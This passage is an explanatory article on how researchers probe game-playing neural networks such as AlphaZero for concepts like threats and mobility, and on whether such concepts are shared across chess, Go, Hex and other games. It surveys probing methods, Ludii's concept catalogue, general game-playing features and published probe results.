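# Identifying concepts that game-playing neural networks share across different games

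## What it would mean for a network to hold the same concept in two games

Neural networks can learn to play chess, shogi, Go, Hex and Atari video games, in several cases better than any person. They learn from positions and results, and what they learn is stored as a very large set of unlabeled numbers. Researchers have still found patterns inside these networks that match ideas human players use, such as a threat to capture or the mobility of one side's pieces. Some of these ideas recur across games. Chess and Go players both talk about threats, for example, although the boards, pieces and ways of winning have little in common.

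A cross-game concept is one that can be defined in several games and that a network represents and uses in the same way in each. For example, a network might use the same internal pattern for "threat" in chess and Go. An apparent match could instead be a game-specific artefact that comes from the way programmers encoded the board, the network's architecture, the training data or the habits of a single game. To tell the two apart, one first needs to understand how the network gets from the board to a move.

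### From position to move

An agent, in what follows, is a system that chooses moves or actions in a game by means of a neural network, with or without search. A standard example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced. Its network is a function

(p, v) = f(s)

that takes a position s and returns two things. The policy output p is a list of probabilities, one for each move. The value output v is a single number, the network's estimate of the final result, on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

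The network receives the position as a stack of grids. In chess, one 8×8 grid has a 1 wherever the player to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else. Eleven more grids do the same for that player's other piece types and for the opponent's pieces. Further grids record repetitions, castling rights and move counts. The input covers the last eight positions, for a total of 119 grids.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines a chess version of the network with twenty layers between input and output. Each layer computes 256 numbers, called activations, for every square of the board, or 16,384 for one position. Each layer after the first copies the activations of the layer before, adds a correction that depends on each square and its surroundings, and sets any negative result to zero. After the twentieth layer, the network splits into two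 "heads", one that computes v and one that computes p. In chess, p covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program then removes the illegal ones.

AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It runs a search (Monte Carlo tree search) that plays out many continuations in simulation. At each step the search prefers moves that it has rarely tried, that the policy output rates as likely and that have led to positions with good values. The visit counts at the end give a new and usually better set of move probabilities, π. During training the program plays against itself, and after each game it adjusts the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside f, so as to reduce

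(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, θ stands for all the weights and c is a small constant. The first term pulls the value towards the result and the second pulls the policy towards what the search found. The third keeps the weights from growing too large. Nothing in this formula refers to threats or mobility, so if the network represents them, it does so because they help to predict results and good moves.

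Silver and colleagues used the same learning algorithm, the same architecture and nearly the same settings for AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. The networks' inputs and outputs also differ. The Go network takes 17 grids and has 362 possible moves, while the shogi network takes 362 grids and has 11,259. Plaat (2020) points out in the textbook *Learning to Play* that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well.

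### Concepts, probes and interventions

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that assigns a number to a position. This definition does not presuppose a mind. For example, "the player to move has both bishops" assigns 1 if true and 0 if false, and a mobility score assigns a larger number when the pieces can move more freely. A researcher writes the function down, then tests by experiment whether a network represents anything like it.

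The usual instrument is the linear probe, a simple model that tries to predict the concept from a layer's activations. Write the activations as a list h. The probe has a weight for each activation, w, and a constant b, and its prediction is

w·h + b

that is, each activation times its weight, all added up, plus the constant. (For a yes/no concept, a further function squeezes the result into a probability.) The researcher fits w and b on a large set of positions and scores the probe on positions that it has not seen. The list w also picks out a direction in the space of activations, the line along which the probe's reading rises fastest.

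For example, a probe might predict the number of enemy pieces under threat from a toy layer with three activations. If fitting produces weights w = (1, 0, −1) and bias b = −1, and the layer computes h = (4, 2, 1) in some position, the probe predicts 4 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 2 threatened pieces. The second activation doesn't affect the prediction because its weight is zero.

An intervention goes the other way. Instead of reading the activations, the researcher changes them and lets the rest of the network run on the altered numbers. In the form that Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, use for networks that play variants of Othello, h becomes

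h + γw

where γ sets the size and sign of the push. With γ = −1, the toy activations change from (4, 2, 1) to (3, 2, 2), and the probe now reads 3 − 2 − 1 = 0: no threats. That change in the reading is mere arithmetic, since the prediction always shifts by γ times the squared length of w, here −1 × 2. The informative part comes afterwards. If later layers use this direction to keep track of threats, the policy output should stop favouring the captures and the value output should fall. If nothing happens, the probe has found a number that the network carries along without using, or one that it uses for something else.

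### Four tests of sameness

Finding a definition of "threat" that works in both chess and Go is itself a problem. Even with such a definition, the claim that networks have the same concept in both games can mean at least four things, each stronger than the last.

In the weakest sense, a network holds the same concept in two games if a probe can decode the concept in each. One probe, fitted on chess positions, predicts chess threats, and a second, fitted on Go positions, predicts Go threats. McGrath and colleagues add two controls that any such result needs. They fit one probe to the raw input, because decoding a concept that is directly readable from the board doesn't show that the network has computed anything. They fit another to random numbers, because a probe with 16,384 activations can easily fit noise. Many concepts in chess and Hex networks meet this standard. But two successful probes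 may have nothing in common except the English word the researcher used for both, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probing measures correlation, not causation.

A stronger claim is that the concept is encoded the same way in both games. In the simplest case, the two probes have the same direction, which can be checked with the cosine of the angle between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for right angles). This test is too strict for separately trained networks. Shuffling the order of the activations throughout a network, and the weights to match, leaves its play exactly the same, so it doesn't matter if "activation 17" does different jobs in two networks. Researchers therefore allow for a rotation, which turns the whole space of activations while preserving all lengths and angles.

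If a rotation is allowed between the two networks, the test is empty for a single concept, because some rotation will carry any direction onto any other, such as (1, 0, −1) onto (0, 1, 1). The test is informative only when one rotation has to fit many concepts together. If the directions for threat and mobility are at right angles in chess but thirty degrees apart in Go, no rotation can match both. Even then the researcher needs a baseline, because fitting a rotation makes even unrelated directions look similar. In the Othello work of Chawla and colleagues, random probe directions reached a cosine of about 0.68 after alignment. Boards of different sizes are harder to compare, because a rotation can't map between lists of different lengths. At 256 numbers per point, a 19×19 Go board gives 92,416 activations per layer, against 16,384 for chess. The researcher has to shrink these lists first,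 for example by averaging over the board, which loses the location of the threat.

The third test is whether changing the concept has the same effect on play in both games. Two networks could represent threats in matching ways while only one uses the information. The value output has the same meaning in every game, so adding threats against the opponent should raise it in both chess and Go. Policy outputs are harder to compare because the list of 4,672 chess moves and the list of 362 Go moves have no entries in common. The researcher has to specify beforehand which moves should become more likely, such as those that carry out the threat, and then check that a random change of equal size does not have the same effect. A stricter version is possible when one network plays both games. Chawla and colleagues used a probe fitted on one Othello variant to intervene in another, where it worked almost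 as well as that variant's own probe.

A researcher who has both games in view can adjust the definition, the choice of layer and the size of the push until the results agree. The last test guards against this by requiring the whole result to hold in a held-out game, whose data nobody used to find the concept or fit the probe. The researcher fixes w, b, γ and the predicted effect in advance, then applies them to the new game. If that game has its own network, the direction must be rotated into that network's coordinates, and the rotation must be fitted on other material, such as a set of concepts that excludes the one under test. Passing this test would justify speaking of a single concept of threat. Without it, the evidence is equally compatible with separate concepts of threat-in-chess and threat-in-Go that happen to look alike.

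### Three settings

How hard these tests are, and how much passing them shows, depends on which networks are compared. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish reusing a learning algorithm from reusing trained weights, and warn that a shared network does not by itself demonstrate transfer. For studying concepts, it helps to distinguish three settings.

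AlphaZero belongs to the first case, in which each game has its own network. So does the early work on Atari. *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning by Transformer* (2022) recounts that researchers tried to play all the games with one algorithm but had to train anew for each. A shared concept would be most surprising in this case, because the networks have no weights in common and only the games themselves or the common training method could have led them to the same solution. It would also be hardest to establish, because of the problems with coordinates and board size described above and because the common architecture could produce spurious matches.

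In the second setting, a single network plays several games. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one set of weights to play up to 46 Atari games at close to human level. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained one network to play chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting row), Connect Four and Hex. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a network trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, which does better on games outside its training set than a network trained from scratch. Because all the games share the same coordinates, a researcher can apply a probe trained on one game directly to another. But sharing weights does not guarantee that the network uses the same concepts in each game. The network of Schultz and colleagues receives a header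 that names the game, and each game has its own text format for the board, so the network could represent each game separately.

In the third setting, researchers test one trained network on a game variant, made by changing some of the original game's rules, its starting position or its board. The network's weights, input format and coordinates stay the same, so any change in a probe's accuracy must come from the altered game. This makes the results easier to interpret, and most of the direct evidence comes from these experiments or from networks trained on close variants together. However, these experiments support the narrowest claim of any setting, because a direction that still represents a concept after a change in how Othello pieces flip may represent nothing in Hex.

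### Alien concepts and the Atari agent

Three April 2015 posts on the forum LessWrong discussed an early version of this question, whether an AI system would divide up the world as people do. In the first, *Concept Safety*, Kaj Sotala (2015) suggested that there may be one best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task. If so, very different learners could arrive at similar concepts. Two of the checks Sotala proposed anticipate the tests above. One, from neuroscience, is to train a classifier to tell apples from bananas using brain scans of people looking at them, then try it on scans of people touching them. If it still works, the two kinds of brain activity have something in common. The other came from translation, where researchers had lined up English and Chinese word representations using known pairs of words and found that other pairs also lined up.

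The second post, *The Problem of Alien Concepts* (2015), dealt with a system whose concepts gain a new dimension. Sotala described a creature in a flat world with a forbidden rectangle. When the creature discovers height, the old rule does not determine whether the forbidden zone has an upper limit. The held-out test in games raises the same difficulty, because a concept fitted under one set of rules is applied to a case those rules did not need to cover.

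In *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015), Sotala argued that concepts are tools for obtaining reward, and used DeepMind's Atari agent as an example. DeepMind had published a map of the agent's internal representations of Space Invaders, in which screens with similar prospects of reward lay close together even when they looked different. Sotala called this a primitive concept space. This kind of organization could mislead later work on shared concepts. Every agent with a value output has to represent how well it is doing, so that representation is common to all games by construction, and anything correlated with winning will look shared too.

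One reader of the post questioned whether the agent had concepts of ship, shield, bullet or invader, and whether it would cope, as a human player soon would, if the ship fired downwards from the top of the screen. The same reader distinguished between using one framework, with identical settings, to train a different agent for each game and having one agent that learns all the games and abstracts concepts across them. These two achievements are still easily confused. Another reader replied that the agent's concepts were bound to be strange because its world consists only of coordinates and patterns of movement, but bet that one could map its representations to the player's position, the height of the enemies and the aim of a shot. That bet corresponds to the first test, while the sceptic was asking for something closer to the fourth.

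Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested the sceptic's second question in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They altered Atari games in ways that should make them easier or about as hard, for instance by stopping the cars in a road-crossing game, and tested trained agents on the altered versions without further training. They also had more than 120 people practise an original game and then play its variant. Across 15 games, people's scores rose in 13, most of them strongly, and fell in two. The agents' scores fell in most of the variants, and even the most robust type of deep-learning agent lost over half its performance on 10 of the 15.

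In Pong, for example, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height, and agents learn to rely on it. Blüml and colleagues removed that cue by freezing the opponent while the ball was on its way back to the agent, a change that should not matter to a player watching the ball. Image maps of what influences an agent's choice had not revealed this reliance, since they highlight the ball and both paddles.

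The Pong case shows that a probe for "height of the ball", fitted and tested on ordinary Pong, could be accurate by reading the paddle. But a falling game score does not prove that a concept is missing, because the network may well represent the ball's height somewhere and still choose its moves from the paddle.

### Reading an agent's aims

The same ambiguity matters more when the concept is the goal an agent pursues. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability (the study of what computations a trained network performs), Neel Nanda asks whether networks form internal representations of goals and whether researchers can identify them. He notes that much work on AI safety observes what a system does and infers the rest. One of his examples is CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin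 was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent still played competently but headed for the coin's old location. *HackAtari* (2024), the first paper on the altered Atari games, notes that reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent's skill carries over to the new situation but the intended goal does not.

Behaviour in the training levels could not have revealed this, because "go to the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same moves. A "coin" probe fitted on those levels might likewise have found a direction for the coin, for the end of the level, or for a mixture of the two, and all three would have scored equally well. To use such a probe as a warning before the agent acts in an unfamiliar setting, researchers need reason to think that the direction keeps its meaning there, which the held-out test is designed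 to provide.

Even if we read the concept correctly from the network, we still wouldn't know whether the agent pursues it. An agent can represent a coin accurately and run past it. To find out, we would have to shift the coin's position in the activations without altering the screen, and see whether the agent changes course.

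## Defining one concept so that it can be labelled in many games

Fitting a probe for a concept such as "threat" requires thousands of positions, each labelled with whether it contains a threat. To compare chess with Hex, the labels must mean the same thing in both games, and labels made for a single game seldom do. The evaluation functions of Stockfish, a chess program, are a convenient source of labels, but they refer to bishops, pawns and kings, which Hex does not have. A definition that works in several games can refer only to what those games share, such as players, legal moves and results.

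Researchers in general game playing, who build programs that can play an unfamiliar game from its rules alone, have long needed such definitions. They mostly wanted them for choosing moves or comparing games, but the definitions can also supply labels for probes.

### Ludii's catalogue of concepts

Ludii, a software system from Maastricht University that can run well over a thousand games, comes with a large catalogue of concepts. Each game in Ludii is a tree of ludemes, which Crist, Stephenson and colleagues (2024), in *The Ludii Games Database*, define as any aspect of a game that people can pass on to one another and whose alteration changes how the game plays. In their description of tic-tac-toe, the tree has branches for the players, the equipment (a 3×3 board, discs and crosses) and the rules. The rule for moving is

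(move Add (to (sites Empty)))

and the rule for ending the game is

(end (if (is Line 3) (result Mover Win)))

A player adds a piece to an empty cell, and whoever makes a line of three wins.

In *General Board Game Concepts*, Piette, Stephenson and colleagues (2021) used these trees to define 428 concepts, named as closely as possible to the terms players and designers use. They sorted the concepts into seven categories. "Properties" covers the format of a game, such as whether it involves chance. "Equipment" covers boards and pieces, and "rules" covers starting, moving and ending. "Math" covers operations in the rules, such as addition or comparison, and "metrics" covers measures such as game length. "Visual" covers how a game looks on screen, and "implementation" covers how the software runs it.

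Some concepts are yes/no and others are numbers. Ludii can read many of them directly from the tree. For example, a game has "hop capture" if its description contains a hopping move with the removal of a piece inside it. Others require playouts, which are complete games that the software plays by itself. Piette and colleagues ran 10,000 random playouts of each game. In Havannah, where a player can win by closing a loop or by connecting certain parts of the edge, 73% of the playouts ended with a loop and 27% with a connection. Better players might well produce other proportions. A page such as Ludii's *Concepts for Game Galatjang Computed with Alpha-Beta playouts* therefore has two other versions, one from random play and one from a different search method.

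The catalogue has almost doubled since 2021. Ludii's *Concept Search* now lists 809 concepts, still in seven categories, with "behaviour" in place of "metrics". In *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games*, Soemers, Bams and colleagues (2024) described 1,494 games using 809 features. When they narrowed their data to two-player zero-sum games, they had to discard 136 features that never varied and 128 with missing values.

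### Games, positions and moves

Most of these concepts describe a whole game. *GAVEL* (2024), which presents a method for inventing new games, describes them as high-level properties that turn a game into a list of numbers, which can be used to measure how similar two games are. Such labels are nearly useless for probing because every Hex position has a hexagonal board and every chess position has a square one, so a probe has nothing to learn within either game.

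Pooling the games is worse, because the probe then appears to succeed. According to a table of well-known games by Piette and colleagues, Hex has hexagonal tiling, moves that add a piece and endings by connection, while chess has square tiling, captures and checkmate. Neither game has any of the other's three concepts, so a probe that only distinguishes Hex positions from chess positions would score perfectly on all six. Adding positions won't help, because each game contributes only one independent label however many positions it supplies. Adding games such as Chinese Checkers would help a little, because it has hexagonal tiling but no ending by connection and so separates those two concepts.

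A concept that varies within a game avoids this problem. It can be a function of the position, c(s), or of a position and a move, c(s, m). Piette and colleagues allow for both. Ludii breaks each move down into elementary actions and attaches concepts to them, so it can label a chess move as a capture as soon as someone plays it. In most chess positions some legal moves capture and others don't, so recognising the game does not help a probe tell them apart. Many whole-game numbers are averages of such labels. The frequency of captures is an average over moves, and the "branching factor" is the average number of legal moves per position. One can probe for the individual values behind these averages.

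The names of concepts in the catalogue can be misleading. "Threat", for example, refers to a condition that a game's rules check. *Measuring Board Game Distance* (Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues, 2023) found it mostly in chess-like games, whose rules have to determine whether a king is in check. It doesn't show whether a piece is under threat in the current position, and it doesn't help a search across chess and Go, because Go players constantly make threats that aren't defined in the rules.

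### "The side to move can win at once"

A better candidate uses only moves and results. Let L(s) be the set of legal moves in position s, and T(s, m) the position after move m. Then

c(s) = 1 if some m in L(s) makes T(s, m) a finished game won by the player who moved, and c(s) = 0 otherwise.

To compute the label, a program plays each legal move on a copy of the position and checks whether the game is over and who won. It can stop at the first win. Nobody has to write new code for each game in Ludii, because once Ludii has compiled a game, it provides functions for listing legal moves, applying them and copying positions (*Optimised Playout Implementations for the Ludii General Game System*, 2021). The same is possible in the older Game Description Language (GDL), which states rules as logical formulas. *Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player* (Kuhlmann, Dresner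 and Stone, 2006) notes that a program can use such formulas to derive its legal moves, the next position and whether it has won.

In one tic-tac-toe position, X holds the top-left and top-centre cells, O holds the centre and bottom-right, and X is to move. One of the five legal moves (top-right) completes a line, so the label is 1. If X plays bottom-left instead, O has four legal moves, none of which completes a line, so the label is 0. Yet O cannot stop X from winning, because X threatens to complete a line at both top-right and middle-left and O can block only one.

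In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones. The label is 1 if a single stone would complete the mover's chain. Either of two cells may complete it, since Hex players often leave a gap that they can close in two ways. If two such gaps remain, the opponent can't prevent the connection, but no single stone completes it, so the label is 0.

In chess, the label is 1 if some legal move gives checkmate. For example, after White opens with f3 and g4 and Black advances the pawn in front of the king, the black queen can give mate on h4. Moves that only win a queen or give a check the king can escape don't count. Stalemate doesn't count either, because it ends the game in a draw.

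A line of three, a chain of stones and a trapped king look nothing alike, so this concept is a demanding test for a network. In *Value Function Transfer for General Game Playing*, Banerjee, Kuhlmann and Stone (2006) used nearly the same definition under the name "Mark to win". Their examples were tic-tac-toe, Connect-3 (where pieces drop down a column and three in a row win) and CaptureGo (where the first capture wins). They added three related features: blocking the opponent's win, failing to block it, and creating a fork like the one in the tic-tac-toe example. All three can be defined using c. For instance, a player has failed to block if c equals 1 for the opponent after the player's move.

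Their program learned the average value of each feature in tic-tac-toe and used these averages as its first estimates in the other two games, on 4×4 boards. It learned to play well after far fewer games than a program that began with the same estimate for every position. Knowledge tied to this definition is therefore useful in more than one small game. However, the researchers supplied the definition, so the experiment does not show whether a network would arrive at it unaided.

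### Mobility, material and liberties

Mobility is an informative concept in some games but not in others. *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing* (Clune, 2011) treats it as one of the three most salient elements of any game, along with payoff and termination. A common definition is the number of one's own legal moves minus the opponent's, counted as if it were the opponent's turn. This number rises and falls throughout a chess game, but in Hex and tic-tac-toe it is always zero, because either player may fill any empty cell. Counting only one's own moves does not help in these two games, because the count is then just the number of empty cells, which measures how far the game has progressed.

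Even where mobility varies, more of it is not always better. Running out of legal moves loses some games in Ludii's catalogue and wins others. In *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions*, Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues (2021) had programs play one another in 695 games, each looking two moves ahead and judging positions by a single rule of thumb. Programs that preferred positions with more legal moves won 57.75% of the time on average, and those that preferred fewer won 43.58%, but preferring fewer was the best of all the rules in 13 games. The results were similar for material, the number of pieces a player owns. Programs that preferred more pieces won 62.09% of the time and those that preferred fewer won 39.88%, but preferring fewer was the best rule in 12 games. Some of these margins may have been narrow, but preferring fewer pieces could plausibly be the best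 rule in games where a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces.

Mobility works as a label whether it helps or hurts the player, because it always means the number of legal moves. In an intervention, however, the researcher has to predict the effect on the value output from each game's rules. If they increase mobility in the activations and expect the value output to rise in every game, a network that shares the concept will fail the test in games where mobility is a liability.

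Mobility is an advantage in some games and a disadvantage in others, which also helps rule out a false match caused only by a correlation with winning. A direction that tracks mobility in both kinds of game can't simply be tracking who is ahead. "Can win at once" can't be checked this way, because it is good for the mover by definition.

Material also doesn't measure the same thing in every game. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) uses the difference between the two players' piece counts, and points out that in Othello and Surakarta this difference is the score itself. Hex has no captures and the players take turns adding stones, so the difference is never more than one and shows only whose turn it is.

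Go liberties are even harder to generalise. A liberty is an empty point next to a group of stones, and a group that loses its last liberty is captured. Stephenson and colleagues found the corresponding ludeme mostly in Go-like games. A researcher could count a chess king's escape squares as its liberties, but would be inventing the analogy. Labelling every chess position with zero liberties would be worse, because a probe could then do well by detecting whether the game is Go.

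### Concepts from the shape of the game tree

Another approach is to look at how the game can continue and ignore the board. In *General Game Learning using Knowledge Transfer* (Banerjee and Stone, 2007), a program finds its own features this way. It starts from the position just after one of its moves and lists every reply the opponent could make and every answer it could give to each reply. It marks each resulting position as a win, a loss, a draw or unfinished. For each reply, it merges the answers that have the same mark. It then merges the replies that have the same set of answers.

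In the tic-tac-toe example, X creates a fork by playing bottom-left. O then has four replies, and X has three answers to each, which makes a tree of 17 positions. Whichever reply O chooses, at least one answer wins for X and at least one leaves the game unfinished. Answers with the same outcome merge, so each group of three becomes a pair, "win" and "unfinished". The four replies are then identical, so they merge too. The final tree has four nodes: the starting position, one reply and two answers. It contains no information about the board, the marks or the number of moves, so a position in Othello can match it exactly.

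Tic-tac-toe yielded 12 such features, three of them variants of the fork. As in the earlier work, the program learned a value for each feature and used these values as first estimates in new games, here 5×5 Connect-3, 3×3 CaptureGo and 4×4 Othello. Against an opponent that took immediate wins and avoided immediate losses, it learned faster in all three games than a program without transferred values. A third program did better still without transferring anything. It looked as far ahead as the first and assumed that the opponent would play the best reply. The program with transferred values did better in Othello against weak or random opponents, which do not fit that assumption. Part of what it transferred was therefore knowledge of a particular opponent.

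The templates are more useful than the values for labelling positions, but they have two limitations. A template must contain at least one finished game, so it can match only positions from which the game could end within two moves. In chess, that excludes most of the opening and much of the middlegame. The set also depends on the game it came from. None of the 12 templates covers a move that ends the game in a loss for the player who makes it, because this cannot happen in tic-tac-toe, although it can in Othello.

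### Generating concepts automatically

Sato and Cazenave (2013), in *Automated Generation of New Concepts from General Game Playing*, also defined concepts by what is on the board, but had a program write the definitions. The program played random games of tic-tac-toe until each side had won 10,000, and found which small combinations of marks appeared most often in each side's wins. One frequent combination was Os in cells (3, 1) and (2, 2).

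The program then replaced the specific entries with variables. The first cell became (x, y), the second became (x − 1, y + 1), and the two O's became "the same mark". A person can read the resulting concept, which is that two diagonal neighbours have the same mark. The program also joined pairs that shared a cell to produce concepts of three cells, including three equal marks in a row.

Sato and Cazenave tried these concepts in Connect Four, on a 7×6 board where pieces fall to the lowest free cell. The program built a rule for judging positions from the two-cell concepts and only ten random games for each side. It played against an opponent that took a win when one was available and otherwise moved at random. When the program played first, it won 74.5% of its games, compared with 57.4% without the rule. When it played second, the rule lowered its result from 40.1% to 29.5%, but a rule built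 from 100 random games raised it to 44.3%. With the three-cell concepts, the program won only 39.7% of its games even when it played first, which Sato and Cazenave attribute to the many unimportant concepts included with the useful ones.

These concepts could transfer between the two games because both descriptions represent the board as a list of facts of the form cell(x, y, mark). Concepts that named X or O did not transfer, because the players in Connect Four are called white and red. In the general game-playing competition for which Kuhlmann and colleagues built their program, the organisers scrambled all such names. The program had to recognise a board from its logical structure, as a three-part fact in which two parts determine the third, and it rejected any candidate that held two objects in one place during simulated play. A concept generator would need a similar step before its definitions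 could transfer to a game whose description uses different names.

### What an abstract definition can miss

A definition that covers more games has less to do with how each one is played. For example, "can win at once" is well defined in Go, but it labels almost every position 0, even those where a large group is about to die. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession, so the only winning move is a pass by a player who is ahead on points and whose opponent has just passed. CaptureGo avoids this problem, but only because it changes the rules.

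In Misère Hex, the player who connects their sides loses. No move can win immediately, so the label for an immediate win is 0 in every position and a probe has no variation to learn from. A more concrete concept, "one stone short of a connection", varies across positions in both Hex and Misère Hex but has no meaning in chess.

Networks may also divide up positions differently from the researcher. A network's value output should be close to +1 whether mate is one move away or three, so distinguishing the two cases would barely improve its value predictions. Its policy output has to favour the mating move, but it could do so using separate patterns for mates on the back rank and mates by a knight, without any general representation of an immediate win. If a probe for "can win at once" fails in chess, the network may lack the concept, or it may have a similar one whose boundaries differ from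 the researcher's definition.

One way to tell these cases apart is to label the same positions with several definitions, from concrete to abstract. *Biasing MCTS with Features for General Games* (2019) describes intermediate concepts, each pairing a local pattern with a move to encourage or discourage. Ludii stores a board as a network of cells, with each cell's neighbours in a fixed clockwise order, so a program can locate a pattern by steps and turns on both square and hexagonal boards. Suppose one probe accurately detects "one piece short of a line" in tic-tac-toe and another accurately detects "one stone short of a connection" in Hex, but a probe for "can win at once" trained on one game does not work on the other. That would suggest two game-specific concepts, provided the researcher chose all three definitions before seeing the results.

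## What probes have found in chess, Go and Hex networks

In 2021 and 2022, three research groups applied linear probes to networks for chess, Hex and Go. Each group labelled positions from a single game, and none tried to match concepts across games. Their studies show which human concepts a probe can decode from a game-playing network, at which layer and at what point in training. Later work, mostly on chess, has made the results harder to interpret.

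### Fitting a sparse probe

To study AlphaZero's chess network, McGrath and colleagues took 100,000 random games from ChessBase, an archive of human play. For every position, they computed the value of each concept and recorded the network's activations. They removed duplicates and sampled up to 100,000 positions to fit each probe, with further sets for tuning and testing. For yes/no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a probe that always predicted "no" would do no better than chance.

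McGrath and colleagues took many of their labels from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess program that scores a position with hand-written functions. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) explains what such functions measure. "Mobility" counts the safe squares that pieces can move to, "space" estimates how much of the centre a player controls, and "threats" estimates the danger from attacks on weak points. McGrath and colleagues used the difference between the two sides' scores as the label. They also wrote 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

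To fit a probe for a numerical concept, they chose the weights w and constant b that minimise

(1/N) Σ (w·hₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

where N is the number of positions, hₙ is the list of activations in position n and cₙ is that position's label. The first term is the average squared error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of all the weights, ignoring their signs, and multiplies the total by λ. With λ = 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.005 to the total, so it is worth having only if it reduces the error by more than that. Most weights end up at zero, which makes the probe "sparse".

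The penalty guards against fitting noise, but it can also hide a concept. Suppose the network produces a high activation on a queen's square whenever the opponent can capture that queen. A sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss the others. Its score would then be imperfect even though the network had all the information.

The score for numerical concepts is

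r² = 1 − Σ(c − prediction)² / Σ(c − average)²

on positions that the probe has not seen. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. For yes/no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy in the same way, so that a probe with 90% correct answers scores 0.8.

They repeated this for each of the network's 20 layers and for copies of the network saved at intervals over a million training steps. The resulting "what-when-where plots" show how well a probe can extract each concept at each layer and stage of training. Since the positions, labels and fitting method stay the same, any change in score must come from the network. A rising score means that the network has put information into a form that a weighted sum can extract, not that it has gained information about the position, because the board already determines every label.

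### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Probes predicted many of the chess concepts well. For Stockfish's total score, which combines all its functions, r² was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. It was very low at the start of training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. Probe accuracy for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, when the network was also quickly settling on standard opening moves.

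Concepts that involve possible moves, such as check and the capture of a queen, became easier for probes to detect over the first several layers. This is partly because each layer of AlphaZero combines information only from nearby squares, so information about a bishop's attack needs several layers to cross the board. Probe scores for "mate threat", which is true when the opponent could give checkmate in one move, kept rising through the whole network. Some calculation of the opponent's next move therefore happens in the network, before any search.

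Other scores peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply, so probing only the last layer would have missed these concepts. In well-trained networks, this happened with Stockfish's functions for threats, material and imbalance (which rewards certain combinations of pieces). McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either discards these quantities after using them as intermediate steps or re-encodes them in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

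The probe score for Stockfish's threats function was fairly low even at its peak, although probes for specific threats, such as a possible queen capture, did well. The function assigns each threat a value as well as detecting it, and AlphaZero may value threats differently. The probe's largest errors on Stockfish's total score also suggest that the label differs somewhat from what the network computes. In 12 of the worst cases, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's functions can ignore a capture in progress because its search follows the exchange to the end, but AlphaZero's network has to account for it.

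Probes could not detect some concepts at all, most of which involved pawns. The L1 penalty may be the cause, since the board has more pawns than any other type of piece and a probe needs more weights to track them.

McGrath and colleagues also asked how the concepts relate to the value output v. They fitted

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

where c is now a list of concept values for the position and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. When the list contained only differences in piece counts, the weights approached the piece values in chess textbooks after 128,000 steps. With Stockfish's functions, material began to predict v at 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important from 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, described a similar order after looking at games between early versions of the network and before seeing these measurements. In his view,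 the version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 because it understood material better, and the next version's main advantage was king safety.

A second training run produced very similar plots, although separately trained networks sometimes preferred different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four networks strongly preferred one reply for Black and two preferred another. The concept results can therefore match even when networks play differently, but these networks all had the same architecture, game and training method.

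### Hex templates and the role of search

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed AlphaZero-style agents that play Hex on a 9×9 board. Their main network has eight layers of 512 activations. Unlike AlphaZero's chess network, it has no built-in information about which cells are neighbours and has to learn this from play.

The nine Hex concepts came from guides for players. The simplest is the bridge, a gap between two of a player's stones that the player can close at either of two cells. Three larger patterns work in a similar way, and another connects a stone to the edge. Two concepts involve ladders, in which one player keeps extending a line of stones and the other keeps blocking it. The last two involve cells that are pointless to fill. Dead cells cannot affect the result, and captured cells effectively belong to one player already.

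For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards. They placed the pattern on an empty board and added random enemy stones. For the negative examples, they scattered the pattern's stones. Each concept has a short-term version, in which chains of stones link the pattern to the edges of the board so that using the pattern is enough to win, and a long-term version without these links. In the short-term version of the bridge, filling either empty cell wins immediately, so these boards also satisfy the general definition of "the side to move can win at once".

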